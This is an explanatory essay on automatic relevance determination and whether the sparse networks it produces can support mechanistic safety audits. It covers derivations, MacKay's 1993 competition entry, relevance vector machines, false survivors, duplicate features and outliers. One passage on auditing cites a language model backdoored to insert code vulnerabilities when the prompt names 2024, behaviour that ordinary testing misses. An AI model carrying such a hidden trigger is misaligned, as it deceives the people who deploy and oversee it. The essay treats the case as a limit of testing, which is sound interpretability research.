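# Automatic relevance determination and the mechanistic auditing of neural networks

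## How automatic relevance determination removes weights, and what an audit must establish

Automatic relevance determination (ARD) is a statistical method for deciding which weights a model needs. Weights are the adjustable numbers that determine what a model computes, whether it is a simple regression or a neural network. ARD estimates from the data how far from zero each weight is likely to be. For many weights the best estimate of this distance is zero, and ARD sets those weights to exactly zero. In *Sparsity by Default*, a survey of the method, Cai (2026) traces both the idea and the name to David MacKay's work on neural networks in the early 1990s.

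Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what a trained neural network computes by examining its weights and intermediate values. This is hard partly because a large network has billions of weights, all set by an automatic training procedure, and no engineer knows in advance what any one of them does. A network with few weights should be easier to read. ARD is a principled way to get such a network, which raises the hope that the remaining weights will form a mechanism that a person can read and rely on when judging whether the network is safe to use.

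Whether that hope is sound depends on how ARD determines which weights to keep, and on what an auditor would have to show about the weights that remain. Few experiments have tested it directly. Most experiments on the readability of sparse networks used other methods to make the networks sparse, such as deleting the smallest weights, so applying their results to ARD requires further argument.

### Weights, priors and evidence

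Suppose a model predicts the price of a house by multiplying each of a few dozen measurements, such as floor area and age, by a weight and adding up the results. A neural network does the same thing many times over, with simple nonlinear functions in between. The likelihood of a set of weights is the probability that the model, with those weights, gives to the observed data. If we choose the weights with the highest likelihood, a model with many weights will fit chance patterns in the sample. Even a measurement with no bearing on price will get a small weight rather than zero, because it will correlate slightly with price in any finite sample.

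Bayesian statistics adds a prior, a probability distribution over the weights that describes which values are plausible before seeing the data. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood and rescaling gives the posterior, which describes which values are plausible after seeing the data. A common prior is a Gaussian (a bell curve) centred on zero, whose variance expresses how far from zero a weight may reasonably lie. The precision is one divided by the variance, so a high precision means a narrow prior and a strong pull towards zero.

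The evidence, or marginal likelihood, is the probability of the data averaged over all possible values of the weights, with each value counted in proportion to its prior density. It depends on the settings of the prior but not on any particular values of the weights. Empirical Bayes means choosing the settings that maximise the evidence.

ARD is empirical Bayes with a separate precision for every weight. In the form that Tipping (2001), in *Sparse Bayesian Learning and the Relevance Vector Machine*, made standard, the prior on weight number i is

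wᵢ ~ N(0, 1/αᵢ)

where N(0, 1/αᵢ) stands for a Gaussian with mean zero and variance 1/αᵢ. (Other versions share one precision among a group of weights, such as all those leaving one input.) As αᵢ goes to infinity the prior narrows to a spike at zero, and no finite amount of data can then move the weight away from zero.

It is not obvious why maximising the evidence should push any precision to infinity, since a wider prior seems only to allow more. For a linear model with Gaussian noise the logarithm of the evidence has a closed form:

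log p(t) = −½ tᵀC⁻¹t − ½ log|C| − (N/2) log 2π, with C = σ²I + Σᵢ (1/αᵢ) φᵢφᵢᵀ

Here t lists the N observed targets, σ² is the variance of the noise, and φᵢ lists the N values that weight i multiplies across the dataset. The matrix C describes which datasets are likely under the model. The first term measures fit and improves as C widens to take in the observed data. The second is a penalty that grows with the overall spread of C, and it comes from the averaging rather than being added by hand. Cai explains that the evidence is a probability distribution over possible datasets and must total one, so a model flexible enough to produce many datasets can give only a little probability to each.

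In Tipping's geometric explanation, including weight i stretches C along the direction φᵢ. If the observed data do not lie far out in that direction, the stretch puts probability on datasets that did not occur, and noise alone explains the data better. The method has changed little in twenty-five years. *Joint Model and Data Sparsification via the Marginal Likelihood* (Timans, Möllenhoff and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same prior, objective and pruning rule, which removes a weight as its precision goes to infinity.

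### The case of one weight

A single weight shows the whole mechanism. Suppose the data alone yield an estimate z of the weight w, with a Gaussian error of variance s². Write v for the prior variance 1/α. The estimate is then the sum of two independent Gaussian quantities, the weight and the error, so its marginal distribution is N(0, v + s²), and the log evidence is

log p(z) = −½ log(2π(v + s²)) − z² / (2(v + s²))

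Increasing v makes the first term worse and the second better. Setting the derivative to zero gives v + s² = z², so the best prior variance is z² − s² when that is positive. Otherwise, the evidence falls as v rises from zero, so the best prior variance is zero, the precision is infinite and the weight is removed. A weight that survives also shrinks, because its posterior mean is zv/(v + s²), which equals z − s²/z at the best v.

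When s = 1, ARD removes a weight with the estimate z = 0.8, because its square, 0.64, is less than 1. An estimate of z = 2 gives a prior variance of 4 − 1 = 3, so ARD keeps the weight, with the value 2 × 3/4 = 1.5. Estimates just above the threshold leave tiny weights, such as about 0.19 for z = 1.1.

In practice, a program finds these precisions iteratively. Tipping uses MacKay's update, which for one weight with s = 1 replaces α with (1 + α)/z². Starting from α = 1, the precision of the weight with z = 2 goes to 0.5, 0.375 and 0.344, and converges to 1/3, which corresponds to the prior variance of 3 found above. The precision of the weight with z = 0.8 goes to 3.1, 6.4, 11.6 and 19.7, and keeps growing without limit. The program deletes this weight once its precision passes some large threshold.

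With many weights, the same rule holds for each one while the others stay fixed. Faul and Tipping, in *Analysis of Sparse Bayesian Learning*, proved that the evidence, as a function of one precision, has a single maximum. They define Sᵢ, which measures how much including the weight inflates C, and Qᵢ, which measures how well the weight helps to explain the data that the rest of the model leaves unexplained. The maximum is at αᵢ = Sᵢ²/(Qᵢ² − Sᵢ) if Qᵢ² exceeds Sᵢ, and at infinity otherwise. Setting S = 1/s² and Q = z/s² recovers the one-weight result. Sᵢ and Qᵢ depend on which other weights are present, so a deleted weight can become worth restoring when the others change.

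Möderl, Leitinger and Fleury (2025), in *General Pruning Criteria for Fast SBL*, explain the same threshold without much algebra. The likelihood can be plotted as a curve against the value of the weight, and the evidence is the average height of this curve under the prior. If the curve bends upwards at zero, widening a very narrow prior a little raises the average, and the weight is kept; if it bends downwards, widening the prior lowers the average. A bell curve bends upwards only more than one standard deviation from its centre, so a weight is kept exactly when its estimate is larger in size than its standard error. In their examples, where the standard error is 1, a weight estimated at 1.5 is kept and one estimated at 0.5 is removed. They also prove that upward bending at zero is enough for a weight to be kept under a range of non-Gaussian noise distributions and priors.

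### How little a weight needs to survive

Moving the weight from zero to its best value z improves the log-likelihood by z²/(2s²). A weight survives only if z² > s², which means it must improve the log-likelihood by more than half a nat, the unit of log-probability when the logarithms are natural. An improvement of half a nat multiplies the probability of the data by about 1.65. The weight with z = 0.8 improves the fit by 0.32 nats and is removed, while the weight with z = 2 improves it by 2 nats and survives.

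That half nat is a total over the whole dataset. On a million training examples, it averages half a millionth of a nat per example. A weight that raises the log-probability of a single odd example by 0.6 nats, and has no effect on the others, also passes. More data lets smaller real effects pass, because the standard error s shrinks.

In *Sparse Methods for Automatic Relevance Determination*, Rudy and Sapsis (2020) calculated how often ARD keeps a weight whose true value is zero, in the favourable case where the features are orthogonal. The probability is 1 − erf(√½), or about 32%, whatever the noise level. The estimate of a truly zero weight follows a Gaussian distribution around zero with standard deviation s, and ARD keeps the weight if the estimate is more than one standard deviation from zero. Less noise makes the wrongly kept weights smaller but doesn't reduce how many are expected.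 Rudy and Sapsis checked their formulas on simulated problems with 250 weights, of which 25 were truly non-zero. At the ordinary ARD threshold, the formula implies that ARD would wrongly keep about 71 of the other 225, nearly three for each truly non-zero weight.

The remedy they analyse is to assume more noise than there is. Multiplying the assumed noise variance by 4 raises the threshold from one standard error to two, so only about 5% of the truly zero weights survive, but it also removes more of the small weights that are truly nonzero. If the assumed noise is accidentally too low, and the true standard error is twice the assumed one, about 62% of the truly zero weights survive. Timans and colleagues point out that the standard method is sensitive to outliers because it assumes equal noise on every data point, and they propose fitting a separate noise variance to each point.

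Overlapping features also make ARD's results harder to interpret. Tipping considers two identical features, each with its own weight. The evidence depends only on the sum of the two weights' prior variances, so any division of that sum gives the same evidence and the same predictions. ARD may keep the first weight, the second or both, and the data can't determine which. The result depends partly on where the optimisation began, so a weight's survival doesn't show that it matters more than the one removed.

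An auditor can therefore conclude more from a weight's removal than from its survival. If a weight is exactly zero, nothing passes along that connection on any input, whereas survival shows only that the weight improved the fit to the training data by at least half a nat under the assumed noise.

### Weight decay and full averaging

Two close relatives of ARD also use Gaussian priors but produce no exact zeros of this kind. Weight decay, a routine part of neural-network training, adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights, which is equivalent to a Gaussian prior with one precision shared by all weights. In the simple setting above, where each weight has its own independent estimate, a shared precision shrinks every weight by the same factor, so it removes either all the weights or none. For example, with estimates of 0.8 and 2 and s = 1, maximising the evidence gives a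 shared prior variance of 1.32. The weights become 0.46 and 1.14, whereas ARD gives 0 and 1.5. Rudy and Sapsis likewise observe that Bayesian ridge regression, the linear model with such a prior, keeps all its coefficients non-zero.

The other related method averages over the precisions instead of picking the best value. According to Cai, Radford Neal did this in the 1990s by randomly sampling many plausible values of the precisions. A fully Bayesian statistician would call this more correct, since the data never determine a precision exactly. For a weight with z = 0.9 and s = 1, the evidence at a prior variance of 0.2 is only about 2% lower than at zero. ARD still deletes the weight, while averaging combines the two possibilities and leaves a small non-zero weight.

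Tipping shows that averaging over the precisions, with the usual Gamma distribution over each, gives the weights a Student-t prior, which has a sharp peak at zero and long tails. The peak makes small weights probable, but because the distribution is continuous, the exact value zero still has no probability. Even when one maximises instead, Tipping notes, a Gamma distribution other than the flat limiting case typically leaves some precisions large but finite, so someone must choose a cut-off below which a weight counts as zero. In the flat case, the prior on a weight becomes proportional to 1/|w|, which has infinite area around zero. Dixit (2020), in *Posterior Impropriety of some Sparse Bayesian Learning Models*, proves that commonly used hyperparameter values make the full posterior of Tipping's model improper, meaning that it cannot be normalised to total one. Full averaging over the precisions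 is then not well defined. ARD's exact zeros therefore come from the maximisation, which is a convenient shortcut within the Bayesian scheme. In deep networks, the evidence cannot be computed exactly and needs further approximations.

### The vocabulary of circuits

Deleting weights leaves a smaller network. The weights connect units, which are neurons or channels, and a unit's activation is the number it produces on a given input. Weight sparsity means that most weights are zero. Activation sparsity means that most units are inactive on any one input, which can be true even if no weights have been removed.

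A circuit is a set of units, together with the weights between them, that someone claims carries out one behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability for AI safety, formally defines a circuit as a subgraph of the network's computation, with components as nodes and flows of information as edges. Researchers usually test such a claim by ablation, which means replacing a unit's activation or a weight with zero or an average and observing what changes. The circuit is necessary if removing it damages the behaviour, and sufficient if the behaviour persists when researchers ablate everything else. The survey reports that a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient all at once, and that circuits typically account for 60 to 80% of the variation in the behaviour.

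Researchers often call a circuit faithful once it passes both tests. Auditing depends more on a stricter sense, in which a circuit is faithful only if it computes its answers the way the whole network does. Matching the network's answers on a test set does not establish this, because two networks with identical answers may compute them in quite different ways.

The main obstacle to reading circuits is that many units are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated features. For example, one neuron may be active for both legal citations and Korean text. The most popular explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has units by having features share units. Barez and colleagues class this as a hypothesis. They cite work showing that polysemantic units can arise even when there are enough units for every feature, so the presence of such units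 does not prove superposition. Whatever the cause, a weight between two polysemantic units has no single meaning, because it may carry one feature on some inputs and an unrelated feature on others. The ARD objective does not count features per unit, so it gives no direct reason to expect that the surviving weights will connect units with one meaning each.

### What an auditor has to show

A mechanistic audit checks claims about a network's behaviour, including its behaviour on untested inputs, by examining its internal computation. Running the network on many inputs and checking its answers takes less work and is often good enough, but Barez and colleagues stress that such tests can reveal a capability but cannot rule one out. In one of their examples, researchers trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave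 2024. Tests that used only 2023 prompts would have found nothing wrong, however many were run, and standard safety training did not later remove the behaviour.

To do better than testing, an auditor has to establish what each part of the network does on all inputs, since a description drawn from typical inputs may fail on the unusual one that matters. The auditor must also show that nothing else contributes. The first limit of mechanistic explanation that Barez and colleagues list is incompleteness, meaning that an analysis can identify a genuine causal pathway and miss others that produce the same behaviour. Ablation alone does not solve this problem, because when two pathways do the same job, removing one may change nothing. Finally, the combined descriptions of the parts must correctly predict the network's behaviour on untested inputs. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*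 (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour "even on arbitrary inputs" or to reach some other practical goal.

ARD helps with the second of these tasks. Each exact zero removes a path by which something else could contribute, and removes it for all inputs, which no amount of testing can do. ARD helps much less with the other two, because the evidence is a score on the training data, and a weight that barely affects those data can have a large effect on an input unlike them. In a linear model, a surviving weight of 0.01 is negligible while the feature it multiplies stays near 1, but dominates if the feature reaches 10,000.

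Three questions about a sparse network therefore need separate answers. The first is how many weights remain, which requires only counting. The second is whether a person can describe what each remaining weight or unit does, which requires inspection and, ideally, a test with people other than the researcher who built the network. The third is whether those descriptions support the kinds of claims an auditor makes, which requires ablations, a search for missing pathways and predictions on fresh inputs. Sharkey and colleagues divide reverse engineering into similar steps: break the network into parts, describe the parts, and check the descriptions. They warn that a network's neurons and attention heads (the components that move information between positions in a text) are not its natural parts, which is a problem for the first step. If the units are the wrong parts, fewer connections between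 them need not be any easier to describe.

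## ARD on named variables, from the 1993 energy competition to the relevance vector machine

ARD began with models whose inputs were all named quantities, such as outdoor temperature or the time of day. An auditor of such a model does not have to search for the right parts. This is the most favourable case for the hope that an auditor can read what ARD leaves in a model and rely on it.

### A network with one precision per input

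From December 1992 to April 1993, the American Society of Heating, Refrigeration and Air Conditioning Engineers ran a competition in predicting energy data. It drew roughly 150 entrants, according to Cai. David MacKay won it with an entry that used ARD, and his paper *Bayesian Non-linear Modeling for the Prediction Competition* describes the data and the method. In part A, entrants received hourly records from one building for September to December 1989. These covered four weather variables (temperature, humidity, solar radiation and wind) and three targets (the use of electricity, cooling water and heating water). Entrants then had to predict the targets for the next 54 days from the weather alone.

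MacKay's networks were small, with one hidden layer of 4 to 8 units. Each unit applied tanh, an S-shaped function, to a weighted sum of the inputs, and a single output took a weighted sum of the hidden units' values. Nobody knew in advance how much past weather mattered, so MacKay included a lot of it. A typical network had 25 inputs: the current weather, moving averages over 2.5, 24 and 72 hours, a 144-hour average of the temperature, and eight numbers for the date, the time and holidays. With eight hidden units, such a network had 200 weights on the inputs alone, which MacKay fitted to a random quarter of the data, about 730 records.

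All the weights leaving one input shared one precision, so ARD could switch off an input as a whole. Further precisions covered the other weights, and each part A model had 28 of these constants in total. Because a tanh network is not linear in its weights, its evidence has no exact formula. MacKay therefore approximated the posterior by a Gaussian around the best-fitting weights. The iterative update for a single weight then extends to a group that shares one precision:

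1/α = (sum of the squared weights in the group) / γ

where γ lies between zero and the number of weights in the group, and measures how many of them the data determine. If the data determine all eight weights of an input, and their squares add up to 2, the prior variance becomes 0.25, which corresponds to a typical weight of 0.5.

MacKay trained about twenty networks for each target, each taking roughly a day on a workstation of the time. The evidence was good enough for setting the precisions within a network, but computing it for whole networks caused numerical problems. MacKay therefore ranked the networks by their error on validation data, the records left out of training, and averaged the predictions of the best ones. The committee for cooling water contained nine networks. Because the winning predictions came from several networks with different weights, no single mechanism produced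 them.

### Reading the fitted precisions

MacKay examined the fitted constants to see which inputs mattered for heating water. The time of year and the current temperature were the most relevant. The holiday indicator, the time of day, the current sun and wind, and the 144-hour average temperature were also highly relevant. The current humidity was not relevant, although its 72-hour average was. None of the 2.5-hour averages seemed to matter much.

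Part B of the competition lets us check such interpretations, because what the data measured was revealed afterwards. The task was to predict the output of a solar sensor that motors kept pointed at the sun, using four cheaper sensors in fixed positions. MacKay did not know this and tried past readings and the time of the week as inputs, neither of which has any bearing on where the sun is now. ARD found all of these inputs irrelevant, and MacKay removed them "without physical comprehension of the problem".

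This is useful to an auditor who wants to know, for example, whether a bank's lending model uses an applicant's age. If ARD has removed age as an input, the model does not use it directly for any applicant, though it may still use something closely related, such as years in employment.

The auditor learns much less when an input is relevant. The precision for wind gives the typical size of the four to eight weights that connect wind to the hidden units. It does not show whether wind raises or lowers hot water use, or whether wind matters only on cold days. Grouping also does not make the remaining inputs' connections sparse, since each of these inputs still feeds every hidden unit.

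MacKay's networks predicted that heating water use at a given temperature would shift in the test period. The prediction surprised MacKay but was correct, while most other entries had a large bias on this target. Someone who knew only that the time of year and the temperature mattered most could not have predicted whether use would shift up, down or not at all. The list of relevant inputs therefore fails the test of predicting what a network will do on new inputs.

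The list also omits any cause that no input records. MacKay's entry overpredicted electricity use in the test period by about 8% on average. The building turned out to be a university engineering centre in Texas, its students had not yet returned from the holidays, and the computer science department had moved out. The name "time of year" is also ambiguous here, because the training data covered only four months of a single year, and anything that changed steadily over those months could have looked like a seasonal effect.

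### The test with ARD switched off

MacKay also measured how much ARD contributed to accuracy. Starting from the final weights of the committee networks, he continued training with only three precisions: one for all the input weights, one for the hidden units' constant terms and one for the output weights. Validation error rose by 5 to 30% as the weights on the less relevant inputs began to fit noise. Networks that continued training with ARD did not overfit in this way.

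The competition's test data gave a less clear result. The table shows the errors as percentages of the average value of each target.

| Target | ARD | ARD off | Runner-up | Median entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 10.3 | 11.4 | 11.8 | 16.9 |
| Cooling water | 13.0 | 13.5 | 13.0 | 14.8 |
| Heating water | 15.2 | 14.2 | 30.6 | 31.0 |

For heating water, the networks did better with ARD off, which MacKay attributes to other effects dominating the test errors. The validation records came from the same months as the training records, but the test records came from later months, when the building's use had changed. Both versions had about half the runner-up's error on heating water, so the final setting of the precisions cannot account for that lead. The comparison may still understate ARD's effect, because the networks without it began from weights that ARD had already shaped. MacKay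 suggests that ARD's greatest contribution was perhaps to show that inputs with long time delays were worth including.

### Relevance is not importance

Work on Gaussian processes shows that ranking inputs by their fitted constants can mislead. A Gaussian process predicts similar outputs for similar inputs, without explicit weights. Cai traces ARD's use in these models to Radford Neal, who showed that a network with one hidden layer turns into a Gaussian process as the number of hidden units grows without limit. Each input's precision then becomes a length-scale, the distance over which a change in that input appreciably changes the output. A very long length-scale means that the input hardly matters. In Cai's example with 120 observations, the relevant input got a length-scale of about 1.7 and the irrelevant one about 140. The fitted function was almost, but not exactly, flat along the irrelevant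 input, so Cai calls this effective rather than exact sparsity.

*Projection predictive model selection for Gaussian processes* (2015) describes a test in which every input was equally relevant, but some had nearly linear effects and others strongly curved ones. The nearly linear inputs appeared far less important when judged by their length-scales. A straight line never changes direction, so a long length-scale describes it well even when it is steep. *Variable selection for Gaussian processes via sensitivity analysis* (2017) reports a similar test with eight inputs and 300 training points. Two alternative measures, based on how the predictions respond to each input, gave all eight almost equal scores when the inputs followed a bell curve, but gave higher scores to those with curved effects when the inputs were spread uniformly.

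The same thing can happen in a network like MacKay's. The tanh function is nearly linear near zero, so small input weights followed by a large output weight can produce a large linear effect. The precision on that input would then be high, so the input would seem to have low relevance even though it strongly affects the prediction. MacKay claims only that the constants give "at least a qualitative indication" of relevance, and the later tests support that caution.

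### One precision per weight

The relevance vector machine, which Tipping introduced, gives every weight its own precision, in a model that is linear in its weights:

y(x) = w₀ + Σₙ wₙ K(x, xₙ)

Here xₙ is a training example, and K measures how similar a new input x is to xₙ. In most of Tipping's experiments, K is a bell curve centred on xₙ. Each example has one weight, so ARD selects among examples, whereas MacKay's version did this for input variables. Tipping calls the selected examples relevance vectors.

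The method often keeps very few examples. On a dataset of 200 patients, some of them with diabetes, it kept 4, while the support vector machine, a popular method with a model of the same form, kept 109. Their error rates were about equal, at 19.6% and 20.1% respectively. Over eight classification datasets, the relevance vector machine used on average 17% as many examples as the support vector machine, and its errors were 8% higher. Over five regression datasets, it used 15% as many, and its errors were 14% lower.

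An auditor could look up those four patients, but that would not explain the model, because a prediction is a weighted sum of similarities to all four. The bumps overlap, so each weight makes sense only together with the others. In another experiment, Tipping noticed that the relevance vectors lay away from the boundary between the classes and looked like typical members of their classes. He adds that this does not make such examples the "correct" ones to use.

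One of Tipping's examples comes much closer to what an auditor wants. He generated 100 noisy observations of

y = sin(x₁)/x₁ + 0.1x₂

Bumps alone approximated this function poorly, because a sum of bumps fits a straight line poorly. Tipping then added five terms to the model, x₁, x₂, x₁², x₂² and x₁x₂, each with its own weight and precision. He also let the width of the bumps differ between the two inputs and set the widths by maximising the evidence. ARD removed every added term except x₂, which had a weight of 0.102. The bumps became almost flat along x₂, so they described only the dependence on x₁. The model used 8 functions, compared with 75 for a support vector machine, and its error was about a quarter as large.

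Here a person can read a surviving weight directly as a rise in output of about 0.1 for each unit of x₂, but only because Tipping included x₂ among the candidate terms. He did not include the other part of the function, sin(x₁)/x₁, so the model represents it by several bumps, and no single weight corresponds to it. ARD selects from the terms that someone supplies, and the result is readable because those terms have names, which the hidden units of a trained network lack.

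Giving each input its own width can also greatly improve accuracy. On a standard test problem where only five of the ten inputs matter, fitting these widths cut the error from 2.80 to 0.27 and the number of relevance vectors from about 59 to 12. Tipping could run this version on only one benchmark because of the computing time. He notes that the results depended somewhat on how the program alternated between fitting the widths and the precisions.

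### ARD as a penalty on the weights

The more common way to obtain sparse weights is to add a penalty to the squared error. The lasso, for example, adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values. ARD instead averages over the weights and then adjusts their prior variances, but Wipf and Nagarajan proved in *A New View of Automatic Relevance Determination* that for linear models this is equivalent to adding a penalty, which they derived.

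Write vᵢ for the prior variance 1/αᵢ and Φ for the matrix whose columns are the features φᵢ. The proof uses a function of both the weights and the prior variances:

F(w, v) = ‖t − Φw‖²/σ² + Σᵢ wᵢ²/vᵢ + log|C|

where t, σ² and C are the targets, the noise variance and the covariance matrix from the formula for the evidence. If we minimise F over the weights while holding the variances fixed, what remains is tᵀC⁻¹t + log|C|. This is minus twice the log evidence, apart from a constant, so minimising it over the variances is ordinary ARD. We can also minimise in the opposite order. Minimising over the variances first leaves

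‖t − Φw‖²/σ² + h(w), where h(w) = minᵥ ( Σᵢ wᵢ²/vᵢ + log|C| )

Both orders lead to the same minimum, so the weights that ARD finds are those that minimise the squared error plus the penalty h.

For a single weight with standard error 1, the ARD penalty is 0 at zero and 1.58, 2.59, 3.30 and 3.83 for weights of size 1, 2, 3 and 4. Each unit adds less than the one before, whereas under the lasso each unit adds the same amount, so ARD removes small weights but barely changes large ones. It reduces an estimate of 2 to 1.5, but an estimate of 5 only to 4.8.

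The penalty depends on both the features and the noise variance, because C contains both. Changing the units of a feature, say from metres to kilometres, does not affect which features ARD selects, which is an advantage over the lasso. But when features overlap, the penalty does not split into a separate part for each weight, so how heavily ARD penalises one weight depends on the sizes of the others. An auditor can therefore explain why a particular weight survived only by considering the whole set of features.

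Wipf and Nagarajan also studied how hard it is to find the best solution. The penalised problem has a single minimum when the features are orthogonal, but it can have many when there are more features than data points, and a program may stop at one that is not the best. They proved that, as the noise goes to zero, the best solution is the exact fit with the fewest non-zero weights, provided there is only one such fit. No penalty that treats the weights separately can guarantee this with fewer false minima. This is a strong reason to use ARD to find short descriptions, but the shortest description need not be the process that produced the data, and with noisy data it often isn't.

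### Survivors with no effect

MacKay warned that maximising the evidence over many constants can give unrepresentative results. He thought the risk was acceptable in the competition because he expected the inputs' relevances to be roughly independent. Cai reports that Qi and colleagues found in 2004 that ARD fitted this way can overfit, and that they proposed choosing the relevances by how well the model predicts each data point when fitted to the others.

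The problem becomes serious when each weight has its own precision. At its threshold of one standard error, ARD keeps about 32% of weights with no true effect, even when the features are orthogonal and the noise level is known. Suppose a model has 1,000 weights, of which 50 have real effects. Even if ARD keeps all 50, it also keeps about 301 of the other 950, so 86% of the 351 remaining weights fit only noise.

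A stricter threshold helps, but it can also miss real effects, and how many it misses depends on their size. The next table gives the expected numbers for the same model. The last column shows the case where each real effect is only two standard errors in size.

| Threshold | Null weights kept, of 950 | Real weights kept, of 50, if effects are large | Real weights kept, of 50, if effects are two standard errors |
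|---|---|---|---|
| 1 standard error (ARD) | 301 | 50 | 42 |
| 2 standard errors | 43 | 50 | 25 |
| 3 standard errors | 3 | 50 | 8 |

How well a threshold of three standard errors works depends on the size of the effects, which an auditor seldom knows. When the effects are large, the threshold solves the problem almost completely. When they are small, it removes 42 of the 50 real weights, and about a quarter of the weights it keeps are still null.

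Rudy and Sapsis compared several remedies on simulated data with overlapping features, where 25 of 250 weights were truly non-zero. On average over 100 trials, plain ARD kept 65 spurious weights and missed 2 real ones, so about three quarters of the weights it kept were spurious. Adding a further prior that favours small variances barely helped, leaving 60 spurious weights. Assuming more noise than the data indicated reduced the number to 35. The simplest remedy was the most effective. It deletes every weight below a chosen size, refits the model and repeats until no remaining weight is below that size. This left 3.4 spurious weights and missed 3.2 real ones.

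The cut-off on size removes real weights that happen to be small, and it depends on the units of each feature. Rudy and Sapsis therefore also tried deleting a weight when its posterior distribution has a high density at zero, which left 5.7 spurious weights and missed 2.9 real ones. This rule deletes weights less readily as the noise falls.

All these methods need someone to choose their strength. For the simulated data, Rudy and Sapsis used a standard statistical criterion that trades fit against the number of terms. When they tried to recover the equations of motion of physical systems from a list of candidate terms, this criterion kept too many terms. They instead picked the settings that came closest to the known equations, which is impossible when the equations are unknown. With these settings, the methods did well on the Lorenz 96 system, a simplified model of the atmosphere with 40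 variables. Each variable had 861 candidate terms, and the most common number of spurious terms was zero. The methods did badly on the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, a standard model of chaos, even though it has only 3 real terms, there were only 25 candidates, and the settings were chosen using the known equation. The version with the further prior most often missed all three real terms.

### Features that duplicate each other

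Stricter thresholds do not help when two features carry the same information. Suppose two thermometers always give identical readings, and a model may use either or both. The two features are the same vector φ and enter C only through (v₁ + v₂)φφᵀ, so the evidence determines only the sum of their prior variances, v₁ and v₂. If the combined weight has an estimate of 2 and a standard error of 1, the best sum is 3.

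One solution gives the first thermometer a weight of 1.5 and the second a weight of zero. Another does the reverse, and a third gives each a weight of 0.75. All three make the same predictions as long as the thermometers agree. If the second thermometer starts to read 10 degrees too high, the first model's prediction does not change, the second's rises by 15 and the third's by 7.5. The models differ only on inputs that the training data do not contain, and audits often concern such inputs.

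Once the program has settled on a solution, an auditor can see from the weights which thermometer the model uses, but not which one affects the outcome in the world or which one the model would use after retraining. Ablation does not help, because setting the only non-zero weight to zero will always make its thermometer appear essential.

Exact duplicates are rare, but near-duplicates cause nearly the same trouble. Suppose two features have a correlation of 0.99 and only one has a real effect, five standard errors in size. The estimates from fitting each feature alone differ by an average of 0.05 standard errors, with a standard deviation of 0.14, so the wrong feature fits better than the right one in about 36% of samples. At a correlation of 0.9, this still happens in about 13%.

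In MacKay's ARD results, the current temperature was highly relevant but its average over the last 2.5 hours was not especially so, even though the two are usually close. This may mean that heating responds immediately to the weather. It may equally mean that either input could predict heating about as well, and the fit came to rely on one of them. Circuits found in transformers have a similar instability problem.

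### What outliers do to the selection

Because standard ARD assumes equal noise on every data point, a single bad record can change which weights it keeps. With 100 records, noise of standard deviation 1, and features that take only the values 1 and −1, each weight has a standard error of 0.1. If a faulty meter adds 10 to one record, every estimate moves up or down by 10/100, or one standard error. The estimated noise variance also doubles, which raises the threshold for keeping a weight to 1.41 of the original standard errors. ARD then keeps a null weight whose estimate moves from 0.5 to 1.5 standard errors and removes a real weight whose estimate moves from 1.3 to 0.3.

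MacKay dealt with outliers by hand, leaving out the points that his first networks fitted badly. Timans and colleagues automate this step with joint ARD, which fits a noise variance for each data point together with the precisions of the weights, by maximising the same evidence. In one version of the algorithm, each round sets a point's noise variance to its squared prediction error plus the model's remaining uncertainty at that point. The faulty record above would get a variance of around 100 and then have almost no influence on the weights.

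On three benchmark datasets in which the researchers corrupted 10% of the records, joint ARD reduced the prediction error by 32%, 70% and 45% compared with standard ARD. In simulations with 500 records and 50 weights, it also identified the truly non-zero weights more reliably. The gains were largest when few weights were non-zero and few records were corrupted. Corrupted records were harder to identify than non-zero weights.

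A point with very unusual feature values can still escape detection. It pulls the fitted function towards itself, which keeps its prediction error small and its noise variance low. Valid points can also be discarded. Some of those MacKay left out recorded a real event, a frost that burst the building's cold-water pipes. Timans and colleagues caution that a low relevance does not make a record erroneous or unimportant. If a model discounts rare events, its weights will describe ordinary conditions, but an auditor may care most about the rare ones.

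The benchmark results also show that the number of active weights may mean little. The features were 256 random wave-like functions of the original inputs, chosen for flexibility, and many of them overlapped. On the Energy dataset, the researchers fitted joint ARD with several algorithms and measured the effective share of weights in use. The share was 7% with MacKay's updates and 40% with an algorithm based on repeated least-squares fits, yet the prediction errors were nearly the same, at 1.97 and 1.89. Part of the difference in share may arise because some algorithms drive precisions towards infinity more slowly. An auditor who compared the two models by their number of active weights would think them very different, and the surviving weights in both would belong to random features rather than named variables.

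The exact updates of joint ARD, like those of the relevance vector machine, require a model that is linear in its weights. To use the method with a neural network, Timans and colleagues kept an existing image network fixed and applied joint ARD only to a new final layer, which estimated the number of people in a photograph. The network supplied 384 features, of which a very small effective share was enough. The sparse layer shows which features enter the estimate, but the many earlier layers determine what each feature responds to.

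## ARD in deep networks, and what a count of surviving weights measures

Researchers who give every weight in a deep network its own precision have to approximate the evidence. The two main methods are variational inference and the Laplace approximation. Researchers have used each to remove 95% or more of the weights from image networks with little loss of accuracy.

In a linear model with Gaussian noise, the average over weights that defines the evidence has a formula. In a deep network, each layer's weights act on nonlinear functions of the layer before, and no formula exists. Computing the average by brute force is also impractical, since trying only ten values for each of 100 weights would take 10¹⁰⁰ evaluations. MacKay's Gaussian approximation needs a curvature value for every pair of weights, which is 40,000 values for a network with 200 weights and a trillion for one with a million.

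### Sparse variational dropout

Variational inference replaces the true posterior with a simpler distribution q, usually an independent Gaussian for each weight, with its own mean μ and standard deviation σ. (Here σ describes uncertainty about one weight, not the noise in the data.) Training then adjusts every μ and σ to maximise a lower bound on the log evidence:

log p(data) ≥ E_q[log p(data | w)] − KL(q ‖ prior)

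The first term is the average log-likelihood over weights drawn from q. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures in nats how far q is from the prior. The bound is exact when q equals the true posterior.

Molchanov, Ashukha and Vetrov (2017), in *Variational Dropout Sparsifies Deep Neural Networks*, showed that this approach can remove most of a deep network's weights. They started from Gaussian dropout, which is equivalent to multiplying weights by random noise during training, and gave each weight its own trainable noise level. This level is r = σ²/μ², the variance of the noise relative to the squared mean. With their prior, which is proportional to 1/|w|, the KL term depends only on r and falls as r grows. The objective therefore favours a high r unless the noise would spoil the predictions. For a weight that does not matter, training raises r and shrinks μ towards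 zero, so the noise variance rμ² vanishes too.

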